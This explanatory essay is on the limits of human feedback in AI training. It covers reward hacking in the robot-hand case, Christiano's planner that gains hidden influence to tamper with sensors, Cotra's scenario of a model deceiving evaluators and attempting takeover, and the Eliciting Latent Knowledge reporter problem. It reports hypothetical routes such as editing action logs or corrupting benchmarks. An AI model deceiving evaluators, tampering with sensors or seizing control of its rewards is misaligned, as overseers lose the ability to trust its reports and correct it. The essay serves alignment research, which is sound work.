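# When human evaluators cannot see or understand how an AI plan gains influence: the limits of human feedback

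## How human feedback trains an AI system, and what the evaluator has to judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system to score highly on a learned model of human ratings. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for what they want, such as a helpful answer or a robot's tidy backflip, but people can usually recognise it. An evaluator is a person whose judgement of an AI system's behaviour is used to train, select or approve the system.

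Evaluators can only rate what they notice and understand. If they miss how a plan works, they may rate a bad plan above a good one, and training on those ratings then makes the AI more likely to choose the bad plan. For example, they may not notice that a plan gains influence, meaning any way of affecting later events, such as money, access to computers or other people's help. Such a plan can look harmless when they rate it.

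### From comparisons to a trained system

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots. The researchers showed an evaluator two video clips of the system's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. Contractors took three to five seconds per pair on average. A simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Rating every attempt by hand would have taken far too long, because such systems practise for hundreds or thousands of hours. So the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rating an evaluator would give, and used it to score the rest.

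Developers of chat models follow much the same recipe, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out in a survey. The developers begin with a model that already imitates good answers written by people. Evaluators then compare pairs of the model's own answers to the same prompt. Next the developers fit a reward model, which gives each answer a single number r, so that the numbers account for the evaluators' choices as well as possible. The standard assumption links scores to choices like this:

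P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted chance that an evaluator prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−1.5)), or about 82 percent. The loss used in fitting is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the evaluator's actual choice, which is 0.20 if the evaluator picks A and 1.70 if the evaluator picks B. Fitting therefore moves the two scores slightly further apart if the evaluator picks A, and moves them closer together by a much larger amount if the evaluator picks B. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82 percent, because the prediction depends only on the difference.

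In the last step, the developers train the system to produce answers with a higher r. They subtract from r a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a constant τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the system's distribution of answers differs from the starting model's. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the system may drift far and exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

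The penalty protects less against evaluators' own errors. If they compare sound answers with subtly wrong ones that read better, and prefer the wrong ones 60 percent of the time, a reward model that fits those choices perfectly scores the wrong answers higher by ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Training to the optimum of the penalised objective multiplies the starting odds of a wrong answer against a sound one by exp(0.41/τ). With τ = 1, even odds become three to two. With τ = 0.1, they become about 58 to one, so the system almost always gives the wrong answer, though evaluators preferred it only 60 percent of the time. A larger τ would reduce this effect, but it would equally limit what the system could learn from the evaluators' good judgements.

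New comparisons can correct a flawed reward model, but they repeat any error that all the evaluators share. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, their system sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score any, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same moves. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and collecting new comparisons during training prevented this kind of failure. The researchers also assumed that 10 percent of responses were random, which accounts for occasional careless mistakes but not for errors that evaluators share.

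Human ratings are now one of several training signals. For mathematics, code and agent tasks, a program can often check whether the answer matches or the tests pass. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes such automatic rewards as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents, and says human preferences serve mainly to make models helpful, harmless and honest. Even there, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), the judge is more often a small network trained to predict human taste than a human. Developers can also let a language model choose the better of two answers using principles that people wrote, a method that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data among the model's training text, although preference data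 in general can come from people or from models. Automatic checks need a verifiable answer, so they are hard to apply to open-ended work such as judging research ideas, as *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) points out.

### The robot hand

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the research, describes an early case of misleading ratings. A robot was supposed to grasp objects, and evaluators judged it from video. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it.

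The training procedure described above is enough to produce this result. In some attempts, the hand happens to line up with the object from the camera's view. These attempts look like successes on screen, so evaluators prefer them to clips in which the hand is nowhere near the object. The reward model learns to score such images highly, and training then makes the behaviour more frequent. Lining the hand up with the camera is presumably easier than grasping an object, so the system can learn to do that first. OpenAI wrote that such policies "trick the evaluators", but this can happen without the system having any concept of an evaluator or any aim of deceiving one.

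OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easy for evaluators to estimate depth. This gave evaluators better evidence without changing the training method. However, someone first had to notice that the hand was not actually grasping the object, which is easy enough with a simulated hand and a simple object.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. A year earlier, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described it in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as a clever solution that "formally maximizes" the objective "but perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If it were rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might switch off its own vision, cover the messes with something it cannot see through, or hide from people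 who would point out new ones. They attributed part of the problem to goals that a system can only partly observe. The task is to bring about some state of the world, but the reward has to be based on imperfect perceptions of that state. In the robot hand example, those were the evaluators' perceptions.

### Three reasons for missing something

The white lines helped because they gave evaluators evidence they had lacked. Evaluators also miss things for other reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish people who cannot see all of an AI's behaviour from people who can see all of it but cannot assess it. Evaluators may also have too little time or attention to judge the behaviour well.

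**The evidence omits the fact the evaluator needs.** The standard versions of the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalise large torques, the twisting forces at a robot's joints. Nobody can see a torque in a video clip, so human preferences could not have reflected the penalty, and the researchers removed it. They also told their contractors to judge only what they saw in the clip. Being careful does not help an evaluator judge something the clip does not show. The robot hand is largely the same kind of case, because the gap between the hand and the object lay along the camera's line of sight.

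**The evidence contains the relevant fact, but nobody examines it.** Amodei and colleagues explain that one would ideally judge the cleaning robot by how happy the user would be after a few hours spent looking at the result in detail, but that training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. Software review now faces the same shortage of human attention. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed leading open-source AI projects and found that code output had risen while human review comments per line had fallen. They argue that the volume of code threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems write anything beyond an expert's understanding. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read code closely without commenting, but the decline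 is consistent with their argument.

**The evaluator examines the fact but does not understand it.** In Lang and Forré's example, an evaluator may have every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture and still be unable to tell whether the proof is correct. A milder case may have occurred in the Atari experiments, where the system trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level of Qbert. The researchers suspected that short clips of the game were confusing and hard to evaluate. Their contractors could press a "can't tell" button, which kept those comparisons out of the training data. The button protects the data only when evaluators know they don't understand a clip, because someone who confidently misreads it will press one of the other buttons.

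A second camera shows a reviewer what the first one missed, but it doesn't help a reviewer who has no time to watch the first one's footage. More time would help that reviewer, but it may not help someone who cannot understand the proof they are checking. These problems can also occur together, as when the decisive line is in a long log and takes a form that few readers would recognise.

Research on the last two difficulties is called scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors at the task being judged. The term's meaning has shifted somewhat. Amodei and colleagues (2016) applied it to cases where a designer may have a sound way to judge behaviour, such as consulting a person about each situation, but finds it too expensive to use often enough. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for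 Large Language Models*, emphasized ability, defining the problem as "supervising systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

Bowman and colleagues' experiment covers both meanings. In one task, participants answered specialised exam questions that they mostly lacked the knowledge to answer. In the other, they had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could question an AI assistant that often made mistakes. With its help, they beat the assistant's own score by about 10 percentage points and their unaided scores by up to 36. The evidence is encouraging but thin. Each task had five participants, and the researchers excluded one from each group who had done far better than the rest without help. The assistant also wasn't trained during the experiment, so it could not learn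 to exploit the participants' mistakes. Four years later, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

### Actions, outcomes and forecasts

What an evaluator can miss also depends on what the developers ask them to judge. Judging an action means deciding whether the step itself, such as a command, a piece of code or an answer to a question, is a good one. The evaluator can do this before the step has any effect, but has to foresee where it leads. MONA, a later proposal, rewards a system only for steps that its overseer approves in this way.

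Judging an observed outcome removes that burden. The contractors who rated robots needed to know only whether the robot had moved to the right, not how to move a mechanical leg. But the rating depends on what the camera recorded, and any harm from the behaviour has already happened.

Developers can try to avoid that harm by having people judge a predicted outcome. A model forecasts what observers would see if someone carried out a plan, for example by generating a video, and the evaluator rates the forecast. Amodei and colleagues saw a safety advantage in rewarding a system for anticipated future states, because it could lose reward for planning to replace its own reward function before it had done so. But the forecast has to be accurate and show whatever makes the plan bad. A computer can search through a great many plans for one that looks good on the predicted video, so whatever the video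 leaves out matters far more than it would with a handful of robot clips.

Influence is hard to assess through any of these judgements because it matters for what it would allow later. Amodei and colleagues would prefer that their cleaning robot keep its water bucket out of a room where a spill could ruin delicate equipment, even when it has no plan to clean anything there. A photograph of the room afterwards would show nothing wrong. They considered penalising empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible future actions and its possible future state, which is roughly how precisely the agent can control what happens next. An agent locked in a small room would have more empowerment if it had a key. But they found that the measure fails in simple cases. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only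 press it or leave it alone. If a bystander writes down everything the agent does, the agent gets the maximum score even though it has hardly any effect on the world.

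## A planner judged by its predicted video: the original argument

Suppose people rate predicted outcomes, and a computer searches for the plan whose predicted outcome gets the best rating. Paul Christiano, lead author on the 2017 paper on learning from human comparisons, has argued that this search could choose a plan that secretly gains influence and uses it to fake a good result. *My research methodology* (Christiano, 2021) restates the argument, which he first made in an earlier post.

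### How the system chooses a plan

The system has three parts. A predictive model learns what its cameras will show if the AI takes particular actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Given a task, the system searches through possible plans and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating:

a* = argmax H(V(a))

Here a is a plan, V(a) is the video that the model predicts for it, and H(V(a)) is the rating that people would give the video. "Argmax" picks the plan with the highest rating, which is called a*. Let U(a) be the plan's true value, meaning what people would think of it if they knew and understood everything it did. The developers want the plan with the highest U, but the system has no way to measure U, so it uses H(V(a)) instead.

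In one of Christiano's examples, an AI designs a new computing cluster and can corrupt the benchmarks that measure its speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each plan has a true value from 0 to 10, and people rate it on the same scale after seeing its predicted benchmark results. A sound design has a true value of 7, and people rate it 7. Another plan builds a poor cluster with a true value of 2 but corrupts the benchmarks so that the results look perfect, and people rate it 10. The search picks the poor cluster because its rating is higher.

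The model's prediction is correct, because the screen would show those perfect results if someone carried out the plan. To predict them, the model has to account for something corrupting the benchmarks, but the video shows only the results. Any two plans that lead to the same video get the same rating, however much they differ off screen.

### The premises

The argument needs five things to be true.

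1. The predictive model understands the world better than the evaluators do. It doesn't have to be better at everything, but it has to foresee some consequences that they would miss.
2. Some plans gain influence in ways that evaluators cannot see or understand. Christiano suggests that a plan might change some configuration files, which creates a security weakness that people don't understand. It might also send an email that looks innocuous but actually asks an outside attacker for help.
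3. This influence is enough for sensor tampering, which means changing what cameras or other measurements show without bringing about the result they should measure. In the cluster example, the attacker could alter the benchmark results.
4. The falsified scene gets a higher rating than any real outcome the system could bring about. A real cluster has to obey physics and stay within a budget, but a false benchmark result can be any number that people will believe.
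5. The search finds such a plan.

The second premise is the hardest to illustrate, because people can understand any example that readers can follow. A reader commenting on *My research methodology* got around this by imagining evaluators who are less capable than humans. Some goblins build an AI about as smart as an average person to assemble furniture. They rate each predicted video by how much assembled furniture they can see. But if something blocks their view for a couple of minutes, they don't notice that a different piece of furniture has replaced the first one. So the AI switches off its cameras, drags in furniture from the office next door and gets a high rating. The goblins think the office furniture is disappearing by magic and keep replacing it, which lets the AI repeat the trick.

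A human evaluator would be suspicious of the gap in the video. The goblins see the gap too, but it means nothing to them. The story helps us imagine having evidence of a trick and not being able to use it. It isn't evidence that people have a similar blind spot, because the commenter made up the one the goblins have. The AI also gains little lasting influence by moving furniture, so the story illustrates the faked result better than the gain in power.

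The fourth premise depends on the task. If a real plan can already get the top rating, a fake can only tie with it, and the search does not particularly favor the fake. A real plan might be able to get the top rating for tidying a room, but this is less likely for designing the fastest possible cluster, because a result can always look a little faster. Evaluators may also distrust a video that looks too good, in which case the best fake looks excellent but still believable.

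### How much searching it takes

Tampering plans may be very rare and still likely to turn up in a large search. Suppose one plan in a million involves tampering and the computer picks plans at random. The chance that it picks at least one such plan in N tries is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N.

| Plans searched | Chance of meeting at least one tampering plan |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 0.1% |
| 100,000 | about 9.5% |
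| 1 million | about 63% |
| 10 million | about 99.995% |

If the fourth premise holds, meeting even one tampering plan is enough for the search to select one, because it keeps the plan with the highest rating. Spot checks would not help much. About ten of the ten million plans would involve tampering, so developers who examined 1,000 at random would have about a 0.1 percent chance of including one, and they would still have to recognise it.

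The one-in-a-million figure is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If only one plan in a trillion involved tampering, a search of ten million would have about a 0.001 percent chance of finding one. Real planners also don't search at random. Monte Carlo tree search, which Christiano mentions, spends more time on action sequences that look promising so far. It could find a tampering plan much sooner if the early steps improve the predicted rating. But if the plan needs several steps that look useless until the last one, it could take longer than a random search or miss the plan.

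### Influence as a means and influence as a goal

The search compares plans only by their predicted ratings. A plan that gains influence wins only because faking the result requires some influence, so the planner can choose it without having influence as a goal in itself. If another plan produced an equally good video without gaining any influence, the search would rank the two equally.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, had already described two other ways AI could go wrong. One resembles the planner's problem on the scale of a whole society, with measures such as crime reports in place of the planner's video. AI makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, but helps less with goals that are harder to measure, such as actually preventing crime. Eventually, law enforcement might reduce complaints by suppressing them and hiding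 its own failures.

The other concern is systems that pursue influence as a goal. Training tries a huge number of policies, which are ways of choosing what to do, and keeps the ones that score well. A policy that seeks influence would score well too, because doing what the developers reward is a good way to gain influence. Its ratings during training might be completely accurate, since the work evaluators saw really would be good. The danger comes later, when the system could gain more influence by no longer cooperating. Better video, which might expose the planner's fake cluster, would not expose this policy because the policy has not faked anything yet.

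Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce such policies. One reason for fear is that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal the developers intended is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training changes policies gradually, so it might arrive at roughly the right behaviour while systems are still too simple for seeking influence to improve their scores. But later systems would be more sophisticated. If they still had an imperfect idea of the goal, seeking slightly more influence could raise their scores as much as understanding the goal slightly better. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

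In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex on a wide range of difficult tasks, using human feedback and other measures of performance. Alex learns that it is a model in training, and it learns how its evaluators think. In some tasks the evaluators hold false beliefs or overlook a harm, so deceiving them earns more reward than being honest. Cotra concludes that training will push Alex to "play the training game", which means making its behaviour look as good as possible to the evaluators, and knowingly going against what they want when that earns more reward.

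While Alex stays in the lab, the damage may be no worse than flattery and white lies. After deployment, many copies of Alex do research faster than people can follow, and the evaluators can judge only whether things broadly seem to be going well. Alex could then take permanent control of its rewards and keep them high. Taking control would also be useful if Alex wanted something other than reward, so Cotra expects a takeover attempt in either case.

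She argued that a takeover was more likely than not, assuming that AI companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that this kind of training is enough to make models extremely powerful, and that the companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She adopted the assumptions about racing and precautions to simplify the discussion, and said she was not claiming they were true.

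Christiano's planner can go wrong with less self-knowledge than Alex has. It has to predict events and compare ratings, but it doesn't need to know anyone is training it. But Alex can start with much smaller deceptions. An AI can get a better rating by agreeing with an evaluator's mistaken opinion long before it can falsify a camera image. If both arguments are right, flattery should become a problem well before sensor tampering does.

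### How likely Christiano thought the failure was

Christiano called the planner's failure "pretty likely eventually", but also "far from certain", and said it might take a long time. He only needed the failure to be plausible, because his method is to propose a way of training AI and then look for any plausible story in which it produces an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he finds one, he changes the proposal or tries a different one. Computer scientists often judge algorithms similarly, by their performance on the worst possible input. The planner argument therefore gives a reason to think that human feedback alone can fail, but not an estimate of how often it will.

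He tests whether a story is plausible by adding detail and checking whether it still makes sense or contradicts something known. In one story, an AI predicted the world by simulating it at the level of atoms. He realised this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. But when he replaced the atoms with a coarser model that people would still find unfamiliar, the original difficulty came back. He added the configuration files, the email and the corrupted benchmarks to test the planner story in the same way.

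Christiano gave himself a 25 to 50 percent chance of finding a training method for which nobody could tell such a story. He expected many people to find this far too optimistic, but replied that theoretical problems surprisingly often turn out to have either a solution or a clear explanation of why there isn't one. He also answered the objection that real neural networks are much messier than the ones in his stories, saying he doubted that a method that failed for simple reasoning would work for complicated reasoning. These are reasons to study simple cases, but they don't show that the failure will happen in practice. He thought theory and experiments should proceed together, and put the chance of no big theoretical insights at perhaps 50 percent.

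He was also more optimistic about AI than his stories might suggest. Replying to a more pessimistic commenter, he wrote that improvised safety measures were much more likely than the commenter thought to work until early AI systems had "completely changed the game". In an interview with Filan (2021), he guessed that the risk of failing to align AI made the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation. That figure averages over futures in which alignment succeeds and futures in which it fails, and it covers every kind of misalignment, so it is not an estimate for the planner alone.

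### Retraining the rating model

Developers can keep retraining the rating model on new ratings of the planner's latest choices. As with Pong, this corrects the model's mistakes but not mistakes that evaluators also make, such as rating the falsified video highly. Christiano's argument already allows for retraining, and in one version he imagines spending 10 percent of the budget on human evaluations of whatever the planner currently proposes.

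The objection is stronger if the rating model is as capable as the planner and learns from the same data, because it could then detect the tampering too. But the developers train it to predict people's ratings, and people rate the tampering plan highly. A rating model that detected the tampering and gave the plan a low score would predict those ratings less accurately. The developers would need some other way to use that information, such as asking the predictive model about tampering or giving evaluators AI assistants.

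People might also catch the planner's early attempts at tampering, which would probably be clumsy. They would give those attempts low ratings, and the rating model would learn to do the same. This could work for a long time, which is a good reason to be unsure when, or whether, the failure would happen. But the early ratings fit two rules equally well, and the model may learn either that tampering is bad or that it is bad when people notice it. If people later approve tampering they didn't notice, only the second rule fits all the ratings.

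Correcting ratings later has a similar weakness. In the *Appendices* (2022) to her essay, Cotra considers developers who discover a deception and replace the reward for it with a large penalty. She expects the AI to learn to avoid deceptions that people might discover later, and to keep using the others. Developers could also set traps, such as an apparent chance for the AI to change its own scores, and penalise it for taking them. Cotra thinks this would prevent some bad behaviour, because the AI often couldn't tell a trap from a real opportunity. But if it found a security flaw that it was confident no human knew about, it could infer that the flaw wasn't a trap.

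Christiano told Filan about a similar problem with an employee who cares only about getting good performance reviews. If the manager reviews the work once a week, the employee may fake some numbers that the manager discovers a week later. The manager can then review longer periods, so that faking numbers no longer helps the employee. This fixes every failure the manager has seen, but it doesn't help with a deception that the manager never discovers, or discovers only after losing control of the reviews.

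Filan asked why anyone would rely on a fix that left such an obvious danger. Christiano answered that the danger might not be obvious at the time. People would struggle to tell whether an irreversible deception was possible, and longer reviews would have dealt with every problem so far. A good record of fixing small deceptions is some evidence that evaluators can keep up, but weak evidence about deceptions that would leave them unable to fix anything.

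### Adding more sensors

More sensors make faking a result harder, because the false readings all have to agree with each other. Suppose extra sensors reduced the share of tampering plans from one in a million to one in a billion. In a random search of ten million plans, the chance of finding at least one tampering plan would fall from about 99.995 percent to about 1 percent. But a search a thousand times larger, of ten billion plans, would bring the chance back to about 99.995 percent.

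Extra sensors also help less if they share a weakness. Twenty cameras that send their images through one computer can all show the same false scene if an attacker controls that computer. In the *Appendices*, Cotra suggests that an AI might also edit the record of its actions before evaluators read it, or change the scoring software to store a thumbs-down as a thumbs-up. She considered these attacks more speculative than subtler manipulation. People would react strongly if they found out, and good security could make the opportunities rare. Separate, well-protected sensors would therefore still help, even if they couldn't rule out every fake.

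Sensors add evidence, but evaluators also have to understand it. They might have a complete record of the configuration change and the full text of the email and still see nothing wrong. Better evaluators would help, but only as far as their own understanding goes. Cotra imagines the Catholic Church training Alex in the 1400s, with the brightest scholars of the age as evaluators. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would probably get more reward for hiding this than for saying it. A more varied group of evaluators might cancel out some individual mistakes, but Cotra expects tactics such as flattery to work on almost everyone.

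### Favouring ordinary plans

A planner may never seriously consider most tampering plans. If it learned from examples of human behaviour, it will mostly propose plans that people might make, and few people asked to design a computing cluster would enlist a hacker. In the calculation above, this could reduce the share of tampering plans from one in a million to one in a trillion or less. Developers could reduce it further by penalising unusual plans, much as the Kullback–Leibler penalty does for chat models. This seems the most serious objection, because the argument depends on the search finding a tampering plan.

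One reply is that a strong penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour would also exclude many good plans that people would not have thought of, and the planner is valuable partly because it can find such plans. Christiano's method rules out training methods that make AI uncompetitive, as well as ones that make it unsafe. A developer who cares less about competing could accept the loss, so the strength of this reply depends on how much pressure developers are under to compete.

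Training can also change which plans the system usually produces. If developers train the planner on its highest-rated plans, one successful fake makes similar plans more likely in the next search. Cotra makes the same point about an AI that tries to exploit a security hole. If the attempt earns a high reward, training strengthens whatever led the AI to try it. People can penalise the attempt to counteract this, but only if they discover it.

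Some researchers expect training to favour honest behaviour even when deception earns somewhat more reward. Honesty may be simpler, because a deceptive system has to keep track of both what it believes and what it wants others to believe. An AI may also learn that cheating is wrong while it is still bad at cheating, and keep that attitude. And neural networks have often generalised better than theory predicted. In the *Appendices*, Cotra replies that a consistently higher reward for deception would probably outweigh a small advantage in simplicity or an early habit. She adds that generalising "well" may just mean being good at finding behaviour that gets a high reward, which is sometimes deceptive behaviour.

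Cotra described the kind of experiment that could change her mind. Researchers would first show that a model has some ability, such as recognising the colour red. They would then train it in a way that seems to reward using that ability, for example by rewarding it whenever it approaches a red object. Before seeing the result, they would correctly predict that the model will do something else, such as approach purple objects. She would want to see such predictions succeed many times and in different areas. That would show that researchers can tell in advance when training will fail to produce the behaviour that earns the most reward, which they would need to know before relying on a planner to keep to ordinary plans.

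## The SmartVault: asking the model what the cameras do not show

Amplification helps evaluators judge the planner's predicted video by giving them AI assistants that break a hard judgement into easier ones. An evaluator who cannot follow the whole plan for the new computing cluster can ask assistants which files it changes, who will receive its email, and whether the proposed hardware could reach the speeds shown on the screen. An assistant that cannot answer the question about the files asks other assistants smaller questions, such as what a particular setting does. This continues until a person could check each answer directly. The evaluator then combines the answers and rates the plan.

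Developers can repeat this in rounds. A person with assistants slowly reaches a careful judgement, the developers train a new assistant to reach the same judgement quickly, and the person then uses the new assistant on harder questions. This should help most when the evidence contains the relevant fact but nobody has had time to look for it, because assistants can read a log that no person would finish. It can also help evaluators understand a difficult point if someone can explain it in small steps.

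### Knowledge that nobody can split into steps

Christiano doubts that assistants can uncover every important fact this way. In *My research methodology*, he describes a scenario in which amplification and related methods all fail because some of what the AI has learned is "inaccessible information".

Training produced the predictive model by comparing a great many possible models of the physical world with videos and keeping one that predicted the videos well. That model can also predict events that no camera records, such as what code is running on a computer. But the search for this model took far more work than an assistant can do while answering a question, and its intermediate results were too numerous and complicated for an assistant to store. So developers have no way to divide the search into small questions.

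An experienced mechanic may be in a similar position. She is usually right when she predicts from an engine's sound that it will fail within a month, but she can't give an apprentice reasons to check. The apprentice can only look at her record, which works for forecasts that can later be compared with events. Evaluators can check a forecast of what a bank statement will show by waiting for the statement, but there may never be a similar test for a claim about who really controls the account.

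Christiano argues that developers who refuse to use a model they can't check will lose to competitors who use it. If developers do use it, the planner may find a plan in which computers outside the cameras' view eventually fake the video, and the assistants cannot tell the evaluator what those computers are doing. How serious this is depends on how much of the valuable knowledge resembles the mechanic's. Amplification would help much more if the most useful predictions came with reasons people could follow, as they often do in mathematics.

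### A supervisor that learns what the planner learns

Assistants might not need to reconstruct what the planner has learned if they could share it. Christiano described such an arrangement in December 2022, in a discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture. One network would have two outputs. The first proposes plans, and training rewards it when people rate the plans highly. The second, the supervisor, answers questions about what the plans would do, and training rewards it when people judge the answers accurate. People use the supervisor's help to make both judgements. Both outputs share the same internal calculations and training data, so the supervisor also learns from the results when the planner tries something out.

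Alfour worried that the planner's abilities would outgrow its supervisor's. If the supervisor can reliably judge plans that run for a day, and the planner then learns to plan years ahead, the supervisor might approve a disastrous plan. Christiano asked how the planner would have learned this, since it would have no experience of carrying out plans that long either. Whatever allowed the planner to improve could also allow the supervisor to improve. Alfour suggested that the planner might learn by acting, for example by finding ten techniques online and discovering that only the tenth works. Christiano answered that the supervisor would learn from the same ten attempts.

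Alfour's other doubt is harder to answer. A planner that keeps notes, runs programs and works with other systems may become a small part of a larger system, and more and more of the thinking would then happen outside the network that the supervisor shares. Christiano replied that people would already be judging the planner's decisions partly by whether they made later systems harder to control. He also thought the argument postponed the difficulty, because whatever stops the planner from controlling the larger system might already stop people from controlling the planner.

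Sharing a network gives the supervisor access to what the planner has worked out, but the supervisor's answers may not reflect it. Christiano said his research concerned cases where the planner implicitly understands something that the supervisor does not use.

### The vault and the diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, had examined those cases a year earlier at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine the SmartVault, a building that uses many sensors and machines to protect a diamond. People don't know how to operate the machines well enough to stop every thief, so an AI operates them.

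Like the planner, the AI searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted video gets the best rating. Its forecasting model is called the predictor. People can follow some of the sequences, but many are far too complicated. A complicated sequence might keep the diamond safe, let a thief replace it with a fake, or tamper with the camera. In each case, the video shows a diamond on its pedestal.

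Like the model that foresaw the corrupted benchmarks, the predictor has to account for any tampering to forecast the video correctly. Its inferences about the tampering are latent knowledge, meaning facts a model uses to make predictions but does not report. The proposed solution adds a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. If an evaluator asks whether the diamond is still on the pedestal and the reporter answers "no", the evaluator can reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

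"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" limits the problem to plain questions of fact. A wrong answer counts as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model has the information to know it. Cotra explained in a comment on ARC's announcement of the work that the thief may use technology no human could understand, as long as people can understand the outcome, which is that the diamond is no longer in the room.

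### Two reporters with the same score

Developers cannot directly train the reporter on the hardest cases, because people would often give the wrong answer, so the obvious approach is to train it on easy ones. Developers let a weak AI operate the vault, so that people can see what happened from the video and the actions. The weak AI sometimes tampers with the camera, but so clumsily that everyone notices. Developers hope that a reporter that learns to answer correctly in these cases will also answer correctly in harder ones.

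*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* presents this as plausible at first sight, because the predictor already has to understand the situation, and putting that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. But the paper also describes two reporters that would do equally well in training.

To compare the predictor with the human, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supposes that both reason with a Bayes net, a network of quantities whose links show which depend on which. Knowing some of the quantities gives probabilities for the others. The human's network might contain one quantity for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have a separate quantity for every point in space, recording what is there.

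The direct translator reports what the model has inferred. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond and gives the human's word for that location. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and reports what a human would believe after seeing them.

The following cases show how each would answer the question "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | Can people tell? | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
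|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps a thief out | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries the diamond away on camera | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A thief steals it and clumsily tapes a photograph over the lens | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A thief steals it and alters the video without a trace | No | No | No | Yes |

Let z be everything the predictor has inferred, v its predicted video and a the actions. The direct translator's answer is T(z), and the human simulator's is S(v, a). Training compares each answer with a human label y and adds up the errors. In the first three rows, T(z) = S(v, a) = y, so both reporters have a total error of zero. More examples of the same kind would leave both totals at zero. The answers differ only in the last row, which isn't in the training data because nobody can label it reliably.

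Training favours the human simulator over the direct translator when people make predictable labelling mistakes. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and a reflection in the glass fools them in ten. The direct translator matches 990 of the labels, while the human simulator reproduces the ten mistakes and matches all 1,000. Random mistakes would not have this effect, since neither reporter could predict them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set labelling mistakes aside, because the two reporters tie even when people never make any.

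Because the two reporters tie, we don't know which one training would produce. It might well produce the direct translator. But if it produces the human simulator, the search can again pick plans that fool people, and the reporter will report that nothing is wrong.

### Better training data

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" turns Christiano's method into a game between a "builder", who proposes ways of training the reporter, and a "breaker", who looks for failures. The builder's first idea is to train on cases that fool the people watching but that someone else can label reliably. For example, a person could operate the vault, try to trick the people watching, and then say what really happened.

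Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and exploits one of them. An observer checks three others and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer will disagree with the operator's label, so the direct translator now does better.

The breaker replies with a more thorough human simulator. It imitates an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses, so it finds number 9 and agrees with the operator. But it still uses only ideas that people have. If the SmartVault AI tampers with the camera using a fact about transistors that no human knows, the simulator will answer that the diamond is safe.

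Amplification could also be used here, with AI assistants teaching people about transistors. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope. The breaker replies that training a network may still be a more efficient way to acquire some kinds of knowledge than doing science. The paper compares a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The second might need far more computation to train. The paper seeks a method that needs only a little more computation than training the unsafe AI, so it can't assume that the explanations will arrive in time.

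The builder then tries imitative generalization, in which developers look for changes to people's own understanding that would let them predict the videos, instead of looking for a network that predicts them. One can imagine these changes as a set of notes. A computer tries different notes, works out how well people would predict the next part of a video after reading them, and keeps the notes that work best. People would then know what the predictor knows and could answer the hard questions themselves.

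The difficulty is that the best notes for predicting videos may not mention diamonds. *My research methodology* explains why with the AI that simulates the world at the level of atoms. A simple search would give each set of notes a score:

score = log P(notes) + log P(videos given notes)

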